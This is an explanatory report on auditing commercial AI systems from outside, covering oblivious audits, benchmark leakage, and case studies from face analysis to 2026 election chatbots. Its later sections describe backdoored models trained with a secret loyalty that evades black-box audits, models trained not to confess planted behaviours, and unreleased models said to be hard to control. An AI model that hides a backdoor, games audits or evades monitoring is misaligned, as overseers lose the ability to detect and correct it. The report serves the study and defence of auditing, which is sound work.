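In many chatbot tests, a tester can't detect cheating by privately knowing the correct answers. A developer that wants to pass a test about elections will give the tester correct answers, and a perfect score looks the same whether or not customers get those answers. In a similar result from the 2025 paper, altering the answers to remove a gap between the groups doesn't make them look suspicious if the tester's own data shows no gap. For factual questions, a tester therefore needs to know what the system normally tells customers, for example from conversations that users have donated. Knowing the right answers helps more when a company can pass only by making its answers worse.

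### Hiding the questions in a larger set

Another defense is to make the company answer far more questions than the tester will use. Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol for this called an oblivious audit. The company and the tester agree on a large set of candidate questions. The company answers all of them and sends the tester a cryptographic digest of the answers, which prevents it from changing any of them later. The tester then secretly picks a random sample and fetches only those answers using private information retrieval, a technique for retrieving an item from a database without the database's owner learning which item it was.

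If the lender from the earlier example has to answer for 2,000 applicants, half of them women, it no longer knows which 400 count. It could bring the gap in the whole set down from 6 points to the permitted 5 by changing 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 answers. But a random sample of 400 will show a slightly larger or smaller gap than the full set, so the lender would still fail about half the time. To be safer, it has to remove more of the gap. The paper recommends an extra margin of

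√(2 ln(4/δ) / n)

where n is the size of the smaller group in the tester's sample and δ is the risk of failure that the company accepts. For 200 women and a 5 percent risk, the margin is 0.21, or 21 points. This is more than the entire gap, so the lender's best option is to remove the gap completely, which takes 60 changes. With 20 perfect canaries, the chance of catching it rises from 10 to 46 percent.

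In the data on American defendants, the protocol raised the chance that 50 canaries would catch the company from 68 to 90 percent. As in the lending example, the researchers assumed that a cautious company would remove the whole gap. This assumption matters a lot, because a lender willing to gamble on a 50 percent chance of passing would be no easier to catch than before, since ten changes in 2,000 answers are the same proportion as two in 400. The protocol mostly takes away the company's certainty, which may be enough to deter a company with a lot to lose.

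The cryptography is quick, taking less than four seconds to fetch an answer from an eight-gigabyte database. But the company has to answer all the candidate questions and run its half of the protocol, so a tester can't use an oblivious audit without its cooperation. A regulator could use one if it had the power to make the company take part. Godinot and colleagues tested the method only on yes-or-no decisions. They note that a company could still improve its answers to the agreed candidate questions while neglecting everything else.

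An uninvited tester can use decoys by sending 2,000 questions and scoring only a random 400. This makes it riskier for the developer to fix only the answers it thinks the tester will score, but it requires five times as many queries. Decoys don't help if the developer has recognised the account, because it can then improve every answer it sends to that account.

### How test questions leak

Every question a tester sends to an API goes to the developer. The developer may promise not to train its next model on these questions, but an outsider has no good way to check. The developer doesn't need the answer key either, since its staff or a stronger model can work out the answers.

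Public questions leak even more easily. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2024) explains that the questions in two popular benchmarks came from mathematics contests and practice exams on the internet, where developers collect much of their training data. It also cites research showing that models did significantly worse on slightly altered versions of a well-known set of school mathematics problems. Such concerns led some organizations to write private questions and publish only the scores.

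Private questions create a different problem, because outsiders can't check whether they are fair. Some companies that run private tests also sell training data to the developers they rank. Bansal and Maini point out that such a company has a reason to favor its customers, and might use similar questions for training and testing. Its graders could also favor a familiar style without meaning to. Bansal and Maini illustrated this by training two copies of a small model, one on answers from GPT-4o and the other on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had GPT-4o and Claude judge both copies on 805 questions. Claude preferred the Claude-trained copy 61 percent of the time, while GPT-4o preferred it 49 percent of the time. AI judges may not resemble human graders closely, so the experiment shows that this bias is possible, but not how large it is in practice.

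A tester who doesn't depend on developers for income avoids the conflict of interest, but still needs a supply of new questions. One way to maintain it is to write more questions than the test needs, hold some back, and retire each one after sending it to a developer once or twice. The tester can then publish the retired questions so that others can judge their quality.

New questions may be harder or easier than the old ones, which makes scores from different years difficult to compare. The tester can check for this by giving both sets to an open-weight model, which the tester can run without sending the questions to anyone. Suppose such a model, trained before the test existed, scores 70 percent on both sets. If a commercial chatbot scores 90 percent on the old questions and 75 on the new, the old ones have probably leaked, or the developer has trained specifically for them.

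### When private questions measure the wrong thing

Secrecy doesn't guarantee that a test measures what users care about. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), Dave, Truong and colleagues simulated a market with six AI developers, 13 benchmarks and 51 types of customer. Language models played the developers, funders and a regulator over 40 rounds, making decisions such as how to divide research budgets. For each benchmark, the researchers measured the gap between a model's score and how well the model satisfied the customers whose needs most resembled that benchmark.

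When all 13 benchmarks switched from public to private questions, the gap shrank on ten. In all ten runs of the simulation, it widened on the other three, which covered following instructions, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning.

The clinical benchmark, for example, was supposed to measure mainly medical knowledge, but the simulated private questions gave somewhat more credit for general reasoning. The developers had invested more in reasoning than in knowledge because reasoning raised their scores across the benchmarks as a group. Their clinical scores therefore rose, although their models had become no more useful to doctors.

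The researchers chose these weights and present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, so "three out of 13" can't be used to estimate how many real benchmarks have this problem. The result also depended on the other benchmarks in the simulation. In a simpler version that used fixed rules instead of language models, the clinical and legal gaps never widened if one of the opening benchmarks tested specialist expertise.

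When the private questions rewarded exactly the same mix of skills as the public ones, the consistent pattern disappeared. This suggests a precaution for testers who want to publish only some of their questions. They can write all the questions together and choose at random which ones to publish, so that the secret ones don't end up rewarding a different mix of skills.

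## What assessments made without cooperation have found

Outsiders were testing commercial AI products without the developers' help years before ChatGPT. Much of the evidence on how companies react comes from a few such tests, on products ranging from face analysis software to a teddy bear.

### Face analysis

In 2017 Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++, sold APIs that guessed from a photograph whether a person was male or female. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested whether these APIs worked equally well for everyone. Two existing collections of test photographs consisted mostly of people with lighter skin (79.6 percent in one and 86.2 percent in the other), so the researchers gathered photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted them by skin type and sex, and sent them to the three APIs.

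All three products had error rates of 0.8 percent or less on lighter-skinned men. On darker-skinned women, the error rates were 20.8 percent for Microsoft's product, 34.5 percent for Face++ and 34.7 percent for IBM's. A single overall score would have hidden most of this difference. Microsoft's error rate across all the photographs, for example, was about 6 percent.

The researchers sent the companies their results before publishing them in February 2018. IBM released a new version of its product that month, and Microsoft did the same in June. That August, *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested all three products with the same photographs and also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered.

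| Company | Named in the first study? | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Errors on everyone, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

Amazon disputed the result. Matt Wood, who ran AI at its cloud computing business, said guessing a person's sex is a different task from facial recognition, which matches a face to a known person, so the study couldn't show how well Amazon's software identified suspects for the police. He also said the researchers had used an old version, and that Amazon's tests of the current one found no significant difference in accuracy between ethnic groups. Buolamwini replied that she had tested what Amazon was selling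 at the time, and that a company whose software does badly at one task involving faces should check the others.

Amazon was right that the tasks differ, but the study's claim was about guessing sex, so Wood's first point doesn't refute it. His point about the new version may also be true, though it is based on Amazon's own tests. Amazon stopped selling facial recognition to the police in June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd. The study, published 17 months earlier, was probably not the main reason.

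### A hospital checks its sepsis alerts

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can kill within days. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital records software, sells a model that scores each patient's risk of it every 15 minutes. Epic had reported that the model's AUC was between 0.76 and 0.83. (AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. A coin toss would get 0.5.)

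*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked this at the University of Michigan's hospital. The hospital was an Epic customer, so it already had the model's scores and records of what happened to each patient. The researchers compared the two for 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63.

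At the alert level tested, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays. Sepsis developed in 2,552 stays, of which the model flagged 843, or 33 percent, and missed 1,709. Only 12 percent of the flagged patients had sepsis, so a doctor would have to examine about eight of them to find one case. An alert would be most useful when doctors had failed to give antibiotics in time, and the model flagged such patients in just 183 of the 2,552 cases.

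Epic objected that the researchers had taken a hypothetical approach and left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, and it pointed to better results elsewhere. One hospital's patients may be unusual, and the two AUCs also rest on different definitions of sepsis, since Epic used billing codes while Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria. But a hospital deciding whether to buy the model would have seen Epic's figure, with no way of knowing how far it might fall under a stricter definition.

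In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model. The company now advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it, had adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and had made the model rely less on whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics. An alert that depends on an antibiotic order comes only after a doctor already suspects sepsis.

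This study has an advantage over almost any test of a chatbot. Epic couldn't have recognized the test and improved the model's scores, because the model had produced them all before the researchers examined them. However, only a customer with thousands of patients could do such a study.

### News questions in 14 languages

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries asked the consumer versions questions about the news in May and June 2025. Journalists graded more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, and separation of opinion from fact.

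Forty-five percent of the answers had at least one significant problem. Thirty-one percent had serious problems with sources, such as crediting a broadcaster with something it hadn't reported, and 20 percent had major problems with accuracy. ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope after his death. Gemini had significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, compared with 37 percent for Copilot, 36 percent for ChatGPT and 30 percent for Perplexity.

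The broadcasters asked the assistants to use their reporting where possible, and those that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks during the test. This made it easier to judge whether an assistant had represented a story accurately, but most people don't ask for a particular broadcaster's reporting when they ask about the news. Broadcasters also compete with AI assistants for audiences, so they have some interest in an unflattering result. That is more a reason to check the grading than to dismiss it, because some of the errors were about facts, such as whether a pope had died, rather than editorial taste.

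The companies said little new. When Reuters covered the study, it could report only that Google welcomes feedback on Gemini, that OpenAI and Microsoft had previously said they were trying to reduce invented answers, and that Perplexity advertised 93.9 percent factual accuracy for one of its research modes.

The BBC had run a smaller test of the same four assistants in December 2024 and published the results in February 2025. It found significant problems in 51 percent of the answers, compared with 37 percent in the BBC's share of the larger test.

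### A talking bear

In November 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that has reported on dangerous toys for four decades, published *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. Besides the usual toys, the group bought AI toys that year and talked to them. One was FoloToy's Kumma, a $99 teddy bear that ran by default on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The toy Kumma told testers where to find knives, pills and matches, and explained how to light a match. When they brought up sex, it went into detail and introduced new topics, including bondage. The testers set the user's age to five on another toy, the robot Miko 3, and it told them where to find matches and plastic bags. The toys' safeguards tended to weaken during long conversations, which a short test might have missed.

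PIRG tested only a few toys, and adults did the talking, so its results can't show how often a child would hear such things. But one recorded conversation is enough to establish that this bear can explain bondage, which a parent would want to know before buying it.

Within days, FoloToy suspended sales and announced a safety review. Although PIRG had tested the toy manufacturer, OpenAI, which supplied its model, also responded, confirming that it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. FoloToy's bear was back on sale by the end of the month, after what the company described as a week of testing and stronger safeguards.

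### Voting questions before the 2026 midterms

Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a much larger test than ISD's. By October 20, 2026, Dewey Digital had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features. It took its questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, though people may phrase questions to a chatbot differently.

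Besides the 13.9 percent of voting-logistics answers that were outdated or inaccurate, Gardner reports that 5.9 percent could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Across all kinds of question, Claude and Copilot produced three quarters of the clear errors. The chatbots also failed to answer 32 percent of voting questions in Spanish and 14 percent of the same questions in English.

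The dataset also revealed a problem that nobody had planned to test for. On October 20, a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had invented its survey results. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) reports that 869 of the stored answers, covering 15 races, quoted the firm's numbers. Copilot gave 298 of these and Gemini gave 13. The chatbots had mostly taken the figures from websites that collect polls, and *The New York Times* had also used them, so those sources failed as much as the chatbots did.

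NPR covered the study in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) and asked the companies about it. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it got similar results through the web interface.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, and testers have raised it too. In early 2024, a group including Proof News asked election officials and other experts to judge several models' answers, and the experts rated half of the answers inaccurate. The group reported this in *AI doesn't have all the answers* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) and warned that it had used developer interfaces.

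How much the objection matters depends on which safeguards were missing. According to Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, Anthropic adds banners to Claude's usual answers that direct people to TurboVote, a voting information service run by the nonprofit Democracy Works. If only the banner was missing, a wrong deadline in Claude's answer would also have appeared in the app, but with a link to the right one beside it. If the app also searched the web or followed different instructions, the answer itself might have been better.

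The nonprofit's reply doesn't settle the matter, because it doesn't give Claude's error rates through the API and the app for the same questions on the same days, and "comparable" could mean quite a large difference. ISD's study also found Claude's answers often incomplete or wrong, but ISD used an API too, so its study doesn't settle the matter either. On this evidence, Claude probably did have a problem with voting questions, but "one in three" is a shaky estimate of what app users saw.

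That error rate mattered more as the vote approached. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.51 percent of American conversations in its consumer app concerned elections or voting in a week shortly before the report was published. Its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) puts the share on Election Day above 5 percent. The company says that its safeguards pointed people to reliable sources, which would help users but doesn't show whether Claude's own answers were right.

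### How often companies respond

Five well-known studies are a poor guide to how companies usually respond, because a test that leads to a recall is more likely to become well known. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and colleagues, is more systematic. It covers 449 reports on the most advanced models, published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations. Of the 1,120 separate findings in these reports, 211 were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described a possible safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks.

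The researchers classed 179 findings as significant risks and looked for a company response to each. They counted a response only if the company had publicly documented a specific and proportionate measure, such as a new safeguard or access restriction, and explicitly linked it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86 percent). Governments did little more, taking up 40 of the 211 findings in a policy document or action, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

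Companies may have acted on some of the 86 percent of problems counted as having no response. A developer that reads a report and retrains its model without ever mentioning the report would be counted this way, and fear of bad publicity or a lawsuit is reason enough to stay silent. But customers can't rely on repairs they have no way to confirm, and the low response rate shows how seldom developers give them a way to check.

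FoloToy's suspension of sales would meet the review's standard, as would OpenAI's decision to cut off the company's access. Microsoft's statement that it had improved Copilot's election answers is probably too vague to meet it. Epic's changes closely matched its critics' complaints, but they would count only if Epic had tied them to an outside evaluation. So the standard may exclude one of the more important improvements in these five cases.

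The review's headline figures combine assessments made with and without developers' cooperation, so they don't show whether developers respond more often to assessments they cooperated with. Sorting the reports by publisher wouldn't reliably separate the two kinds, because an academic may have been given special access and a government institute may have used an ordinary account.

Even if tests could be cleanly divided into those done with and without developers' cooperation, developers' responses to the two groups would be hard to compare. Developers choose which tests to cooperate with, and may favor those whose findings they already intend to act on. A cooperating developer often hears about a flaw before the model's release and can fix it without any public record, while a developer that learns of a flaw from the news has more reason to announce a response. A higher rate of documented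 responses to uninvited tests could therefore reflect publicity rather than more repairs.

### What before-and-after comparisons can show

The strongest evidence that publication changes a product comes from FoloToy's bear. The company stopped selling it within days of PIRG's report and cited the findings. Hardly anything else could explain the timing, so the report changed what was on sale, at least for a while. The bear later returned to sale, and only a new test could show whether it was much safer.

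The face analysis studies are better evidence than most because they include two companies, Amazon and Kairos, that the first study hadn't named. The three named companies cut their overall error rates by between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points, and their error rates on darker-skinned women by between 17.7 and 30.4 points. They ended with much lower overall error rates than Amazon and Kairos. But nobody had tested those two in 2017, so they may also have improved, from a worse starting point.

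Even if Amazon's software had been no better than a coin toss on darker-skinned women in 2017, with an error rate of 50 percent, its rate would have fallen by only 18.6 points to reach 31.4. That is slightly more than IBM's improvement of 17.7 points, slightly less than Microsoft's 19.3, and well below Face++'s 30.4. So unless Amazon's software had been worse than chance, general progress in the industry can't easily explain Face++'s improvement. It could explain IBM's only if Amazon's software had started out little better than chance.

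Other explanations remain. The researchers didn't choose the companies at random, and the named ones may have been readier than others to invest in a fix. IBM's new version appeared so soon after publication that some of the work had probably begun earlier. Because all three companies had the results before the public did, the comparison can't separate the effect of publicity from that of learning about the flaw. The retest also used the same photographs, so a company may have improved mainly on faces like those. Still, errors fell sharply soon after the study, and two companies outside it lagged far behind. The study more likely than not caused a good part of the improvement.

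Raji and Buolamwini (2023) were less optimistic about the wider effect of such work, writing in *Actionable Auditing Revisited* that turning audits into accountability remains difficult. A company can fix a flaw that an audit reports without changing how it looks for other flaws.

The BBC's figures are weaker evidence. The share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 to 37 percent after the first study came out, but all four companies were releasing better models anyway, and there was no assistant whose results had not been publicized to compare them with. *AI and Elections*, by the States United Democracy Center, a nonprofit that works on American elections, has a similar limitation. The center collected 497 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI in six states in the autumn of 2025, and 402 answers in three of those states in early 2026. It noticed improvements, although the products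 still directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. The second round covered fewer states and used different account settings, so some of any change could come from those differences.

Gardner published the results of her 2026 election tests on October 26, too late to have caused the changes Anthropic and OpenAI made to their products' voting information. Anthropic described its new safeguards on October 14, and The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) reported the next day that Claude would draw on Democracy Works' database. On October 20, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that official voting information from the same nonprofit was live in ChatGPT. Some of the October answers may date from before these changes, in which case the test partly measured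 products that had been replaced by the time she published.

ISD's study remains a possible cause. It came out on September 3, and a week later Nix (2026) reported on the errors in chatbots' voting answers in *TIME*'s *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*. But Anthropic had already set out election safeguards in April, before ISD collected any answers, and every developer knew when the election was, so they would probably have acted in October even if no one had tested them. The same uncertainty arose in 2024. Anthropic announced a pop-up linking to TurboVote shortly after Proof News and its partners had run their test, but Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* gives no sign that the test prompted it.

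Testers could get better evidence by staggering publication. Suppose a group tests ten chatbots on the same day and each gives wrong answers to 20 percent of the questions. It publishes the results for five of them, chosen at random, and holds back the rest for two months. It then tests all ten again with new questions. If the error rate has fallen to 10 percent among the published five and 16 percent among the others, publication accounts for about 6 of the 10 points, and general progress for the other 4. Ten products are too few for a precise estimate, and the unpublished companies might read about their rivals and check their own chatbots. (Amazon had six months to do this with *Gender Shades*, and still got nearly a third of darker-skinned women wrong.)

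Holding back results also leaves some customers uninformed for two months. That might be acceptable for a badly sourced news summary, but it would be hard to justify for a sepsis alert that misses two-thirds of cases or a wrong registration deadline in October.

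## What the public interface cannot show

The election, news and toy tests all measured answers that a customer could get. An outsider may also want to know whether a system has a flaw that almost nobody triggers, or how well its developer protects the weights, and customer access is a poor way to find out. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. Later experiments support much of their argument, but suggest that access to a model's internals helps less reliably than one might expect.

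### The argument for deeper access

A chatbot accepts far more possible messages than anyone could send, so a tester must guess which ones matter. Guessing works badly against a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A tester with white-box access can use gradients to calculate which change to an input would push the model furthest toward a bad answer. These inputs often look like gibberish that people would be unlikely to try. The tester can also alter the model's activations directly, which can bring out a failure without the words that normally trigger it.

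Black-box access also prevents testers from examining a system's parts separately. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a weapon, an outsider can't tell whether the model declined or a filter blocked its answer. The difference matters if somebody later finds a way around the filter. A developer can let testers switch the filter off or study it by itself. OpenAI and Anthropic have given British and American government testers several versions of their safety filters and details of known vulnerabilities, according to Charnock and colleagues.

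Casper and colleagues also warn that black-box results can mislead, because they depend on which questions the tester chose, and a developer who knows the questions can fix the answers to those and nothing else. A hiring model might pass a simple discrimination test and still rely on applicants' sex in ways the test missed. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a test that uses steering vectors, which are sets of numbers that push a model's activations toward a concept when added to them. In the hiring example, the tester would leave the résumé unchanged, push the model's internal representation of the applicant toward "woman", and see whether the decision changed. This method often found substantial bias where an ordinary black-box test found little. The researchers then confirmed some of that bias with a different black-box test, so the first test's design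 explains part of what it missed.

Asking a chatbot to explain itself doesn't help much, because the reasons language models give tend not to match how they reached their answers. Suppose a tester suspects a chatbot of flattering users by agreeing with their politics. Through the public interface, the tester can only pose as a conservative and a liberal many times and compare the answers. With access to the model's internal activations, the tester can train a simple program to guess the user's politics from them. If the program can't, the chatbot probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. If it can, the tester still has to find out whether the chatbot uses that information.

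### Experiments with planted flaws

Researchers can check these arguments by planting a flaw in a model and seeing which methods find it. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen 2.5 to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, that would benefit one particular politician. The models did so in about 70 percent of test conversations with users whose extreme views, if acted on, would help that politician, and almost never in other conversations.

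Five black-box techniques never exposed the models' loyalty to a politician when the testers didn't know which politician it was, even if they knew what kind of user triggered it. When they did know the politician, the best technique for each model worked 10 to 17 percent of the time. An AI monitor that read samples of the training data, a form of outside-the-box information, did find examples that taught the behavior, though it became less precise as those examples made up less of the data.

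White-box tools did less well in a larger experiment. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted one of 14 behaviors, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, in each of 56 models and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. It succeeded 35.5 percent of the time with ordinary chat access and 58.0 percent with the best black-box tool. No white-box tool matched the best black-box ones, and one that pushed the model's activations toward honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3 percent.

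The best black-box tools made the model continue raw text or finish an answer the tester had started, which chat apps don't normally allow, so an uninvited tester should expect something closer to the 35.5 percent. The agent also often failed to use good evidence from its tools, so a better investigator might benefit more from white-box access. The benefit also seems to depend on the flaw. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), all three white-box tools helped an agent find planted racial bias in clinical models, but steering made it worse at finding age bias.

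The most encouraging result for black-box testing comes from *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, 2026). The researchers trained 32 models to predict how stroke patients would fare and planted a flaw in 24 of them, such as treating a known risk factor as protective. GPT-6 Astra could only request predictions, but it found the flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. Seeing the weights of two models without planted flaws barely improved its descriptions of those models. However, 60 percent of the 1,089 reported problems that the researchers could check were false or trivial, and most of those were real but very small.

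These stroke models take 25 inputs, whereas a chatbot takes any text. The instructions also named the three kinds of flaw to look for, and a script written for the purpose found all 24. Black-box testing therefore seems to work well when a system has few inputs and the tester knows what sort of flaw to expect, neither of which was true in the case of the secret loyalty.

It's still unclear how much white-box access would reveal about the leading commercial models. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluators who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

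### Rare failures

Suppose one in every 100,000 of a chatbot's conversations includes advice that could kill someone. In a billion conversations, that would happen about 10,000 times. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 300,000 independent conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing it even once. A study of 400 answers, the number ISD collected from each model, would have a 0.4 percent chance of catching it. At the Stanford team's limit of 150 questions every three hours on chatbot websites, asking 300,000 questions would take 250 days. An API is faster, but somebody still has to grade the answers, and the result may not apply to the app.

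Rare failures can be even harder to find if they occur only in particular circumstances. If one user in a million has the views that trigger the secret loyalty, and the model then encourages violence 70 percent of the time, a billion conversations with different users would include about 700 such failures. But a tester sampling at random would need about 4.3 million conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. A tester who knew which politician and which views to mention would have a 97 percent chance with three conversations, since the chance of seeing no failure in three is 0.3³, or about 3 percent. A tip from an employee, or a look at the training data, could reveal what to mention and save millions of queries.

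With grey-box access to sampling probabilities, a tester can learn from a single answer that a wrong digit had a one in 100,000 chance of appearing, but only for one question and one word at a time. Dangerous medical advice can take so many forms that the tester can't simply look up its probability.

### Systems that outsiders can't reach

A tester with an ordinary account can't query models that the developer hasn't yet released, keeps for its own staff, or offers only to selected customers. This is probably the largest gap in assessment without cooperation, and it may be growing.

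Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They told her that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have become difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. People at both companies are debating whether to keep future models of this kind for internal use only.

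Her sources are anonymous, and some may want their employers to slow down. But the gap in ability is easy to believe, because the companies have shown some of the results. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 150 years. These results are some evidence of what the models can do, but outsiders didn't choose the problems and can't test the models on others.

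Mills attributes some of the industry's most serious safety incidents to unreleased models, including the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. If both companies stop releasing their strongest models, outsiders will only be able to test weaker ones.

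Even a company that releases its best model has other systems that the public cannot use. Brundage and colleagues list experimental versions, previews for partners, models adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. A good result for the public chatbot may be accurate and still be weak evidence about these other systems.

Outsiders can sometimes get around a restriction by working with a customer. The University of Michigan could check Epic's sepsis alerts because its hospital had bought them. A tester without the developer's cooperation can't check a new model until it is released, and customers may have used it for weeks by the time the results are ready.

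### Security, training data and decisions

A developer can protect its API well and still store its weights carelessly. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the filters that outsiders had tested. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two leading developers have had research secrets stolen. An uninvited tester can't responsibly investigate this kind of security, because breaking into a company's computers to test them is a crime.

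Outputs sometimes reveal training data. Midjourney's near-copies of copyrighted images were a strong sign that it had trained on the originals or on copies of them. But if testers can't get a model to reproduce a picture, that proves very little, since the model may have learned from the picture without being able to reproduce it. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who examined widely used training datasets directly and found hateful, sexual and child-abuse-related material that others had overlooked.

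Outsiders are even less likely to reconstruct a developer's decisions. Cen and Alur recount that around 2017, a formula behind Facebook's news feed gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". Facebook's data scientists later found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The public learned of this in 2021 from a whistleblower. An outside tester could have noticed that the feed was full of angry posts, but could hardly have discovered the formula or what the company knew about its effects.

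### What black-box tests do better

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) compares black-box evaluation to doing biology without a microscope and says it mostly amounts to asking a machine whether it is safe. This is a fair criticism of a test that asks a chatbot about its own intentions, but not of ISD's test, which compared the chatbots' answers with official election rules.

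Cen and Alur prefer to compare a black-box test to crash-testing a car. They argue that outsiders should always have at least black-box access, because other evidence often doesn't show how a model behaves. The same training data can produce very different models, so an auditor who had read all of it still wouldn't know how a particular chatbot answers questions about voting. Knowing the training procedure or the model's architecture wouldn't be enough either.

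Testers can also keep using the same black-box test after a developer redesigns its model, and can use it on several companies' products. ISD, for example, put the same questions to six models. White-box methods often need to be adapted to each model. A test that collects only outputs exposes fewer trade secrets.

Testing the finished product also has the advantage of measuring what customers use. Studying the model alone could give the wrong impression. A good filter may make a product fairly safe even if the underlying model readily explains how to make a weapon. And a model that refuses a harmful request may still cause harm when another program splits it into innocent-looking steps.

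Sometimes a black-box test is all the law requires. New York City makes employers who use automated hiring tools commission yearly bias audits, which compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races. Cen and Alur doubt that an auditor with suitable applicant data needs more than the tool's outputs to make this comparison.

They accept that other audits require deeper access, so they disagree with Casper and colleagues less than it might seem. They also suggest that regulators could get this access if the law presumed that a system doesn't comply, because the developer would then have to produce convincing evidence that it does.

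### Published weights

Many of these limits don't apply to open-weight models, because outsiders can examine them, retrain them, or run 300,000 conversations with them without the developer's help. Lamerton and Roger, and Sheshadri and colleagues, needed this access because they had to retrain models.

Published weights can even help with testing closed models. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who used gradients to design attacks on open-weight models, then tried them on the closed ones. A tester can use an open model to find promising questions and then put them to the commercial product, if its terms allow that.

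But testers can't tell from the weights alone how a hosted product behaves, even if the host serves exactly the published version, because the company adds its own instructions and filters. A tester who downloads the model behind a talking toy bear might find that it explains how to light a match. The tester would have to talk to the bear to learn whether the company's filter stops that explanation from reaching a child. The filter might also let through something the tester never thought to try on the model.

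### Access levels and assurance levels

Two proposed scales show how much less access evaluators have without a developer's cooperation than researchers recommend. One, from Charnock and colleagues, runs from AL1 to AL3 and describes the access a developer gives an outside evaluator.

At AL1, evaluators can query a model before its release, including versions without safety training or filters. They can read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering). They also get the system prompt, some information about training and at least 20 working days for testing. AL2 adds fine-tuning, sampling probabilities and more detail about the developer's own tests. AL3 adds full white-box access, a detailed breakdown of the training data, complete internal reports and more time. In January 2026, the authors thought leading developers could already offer AL2.

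Assessment without the developer's cooperation falls below AL1, though it can include some of the access found at higher levels. Some developers let any paying customer fine-tune certain models, which is a form of AL2 access. Published weights give a tester the model access of AL3, but the tester may still lack information that an AL1 evaluator gets, such as a hosted product's system prompt.

Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, describe how confident auditors can be in their conclusions about a company's safety and security.

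| Level | Duration | Main access | What auditors could detect | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several model versions through an API, some internal documents | Obvious dangerous abilities, glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that are hard to draw out, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months | Grey-box access, extensive documents, staff interviews | Negligence, cherry-picked test results | Undisclosed systems, sophisticated fraud |
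| AAL-3 | Years | White-box access, authority to examine anything | Most concealment, major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Unannounced inspections, tamper-evident records, hardware checks | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading detection |

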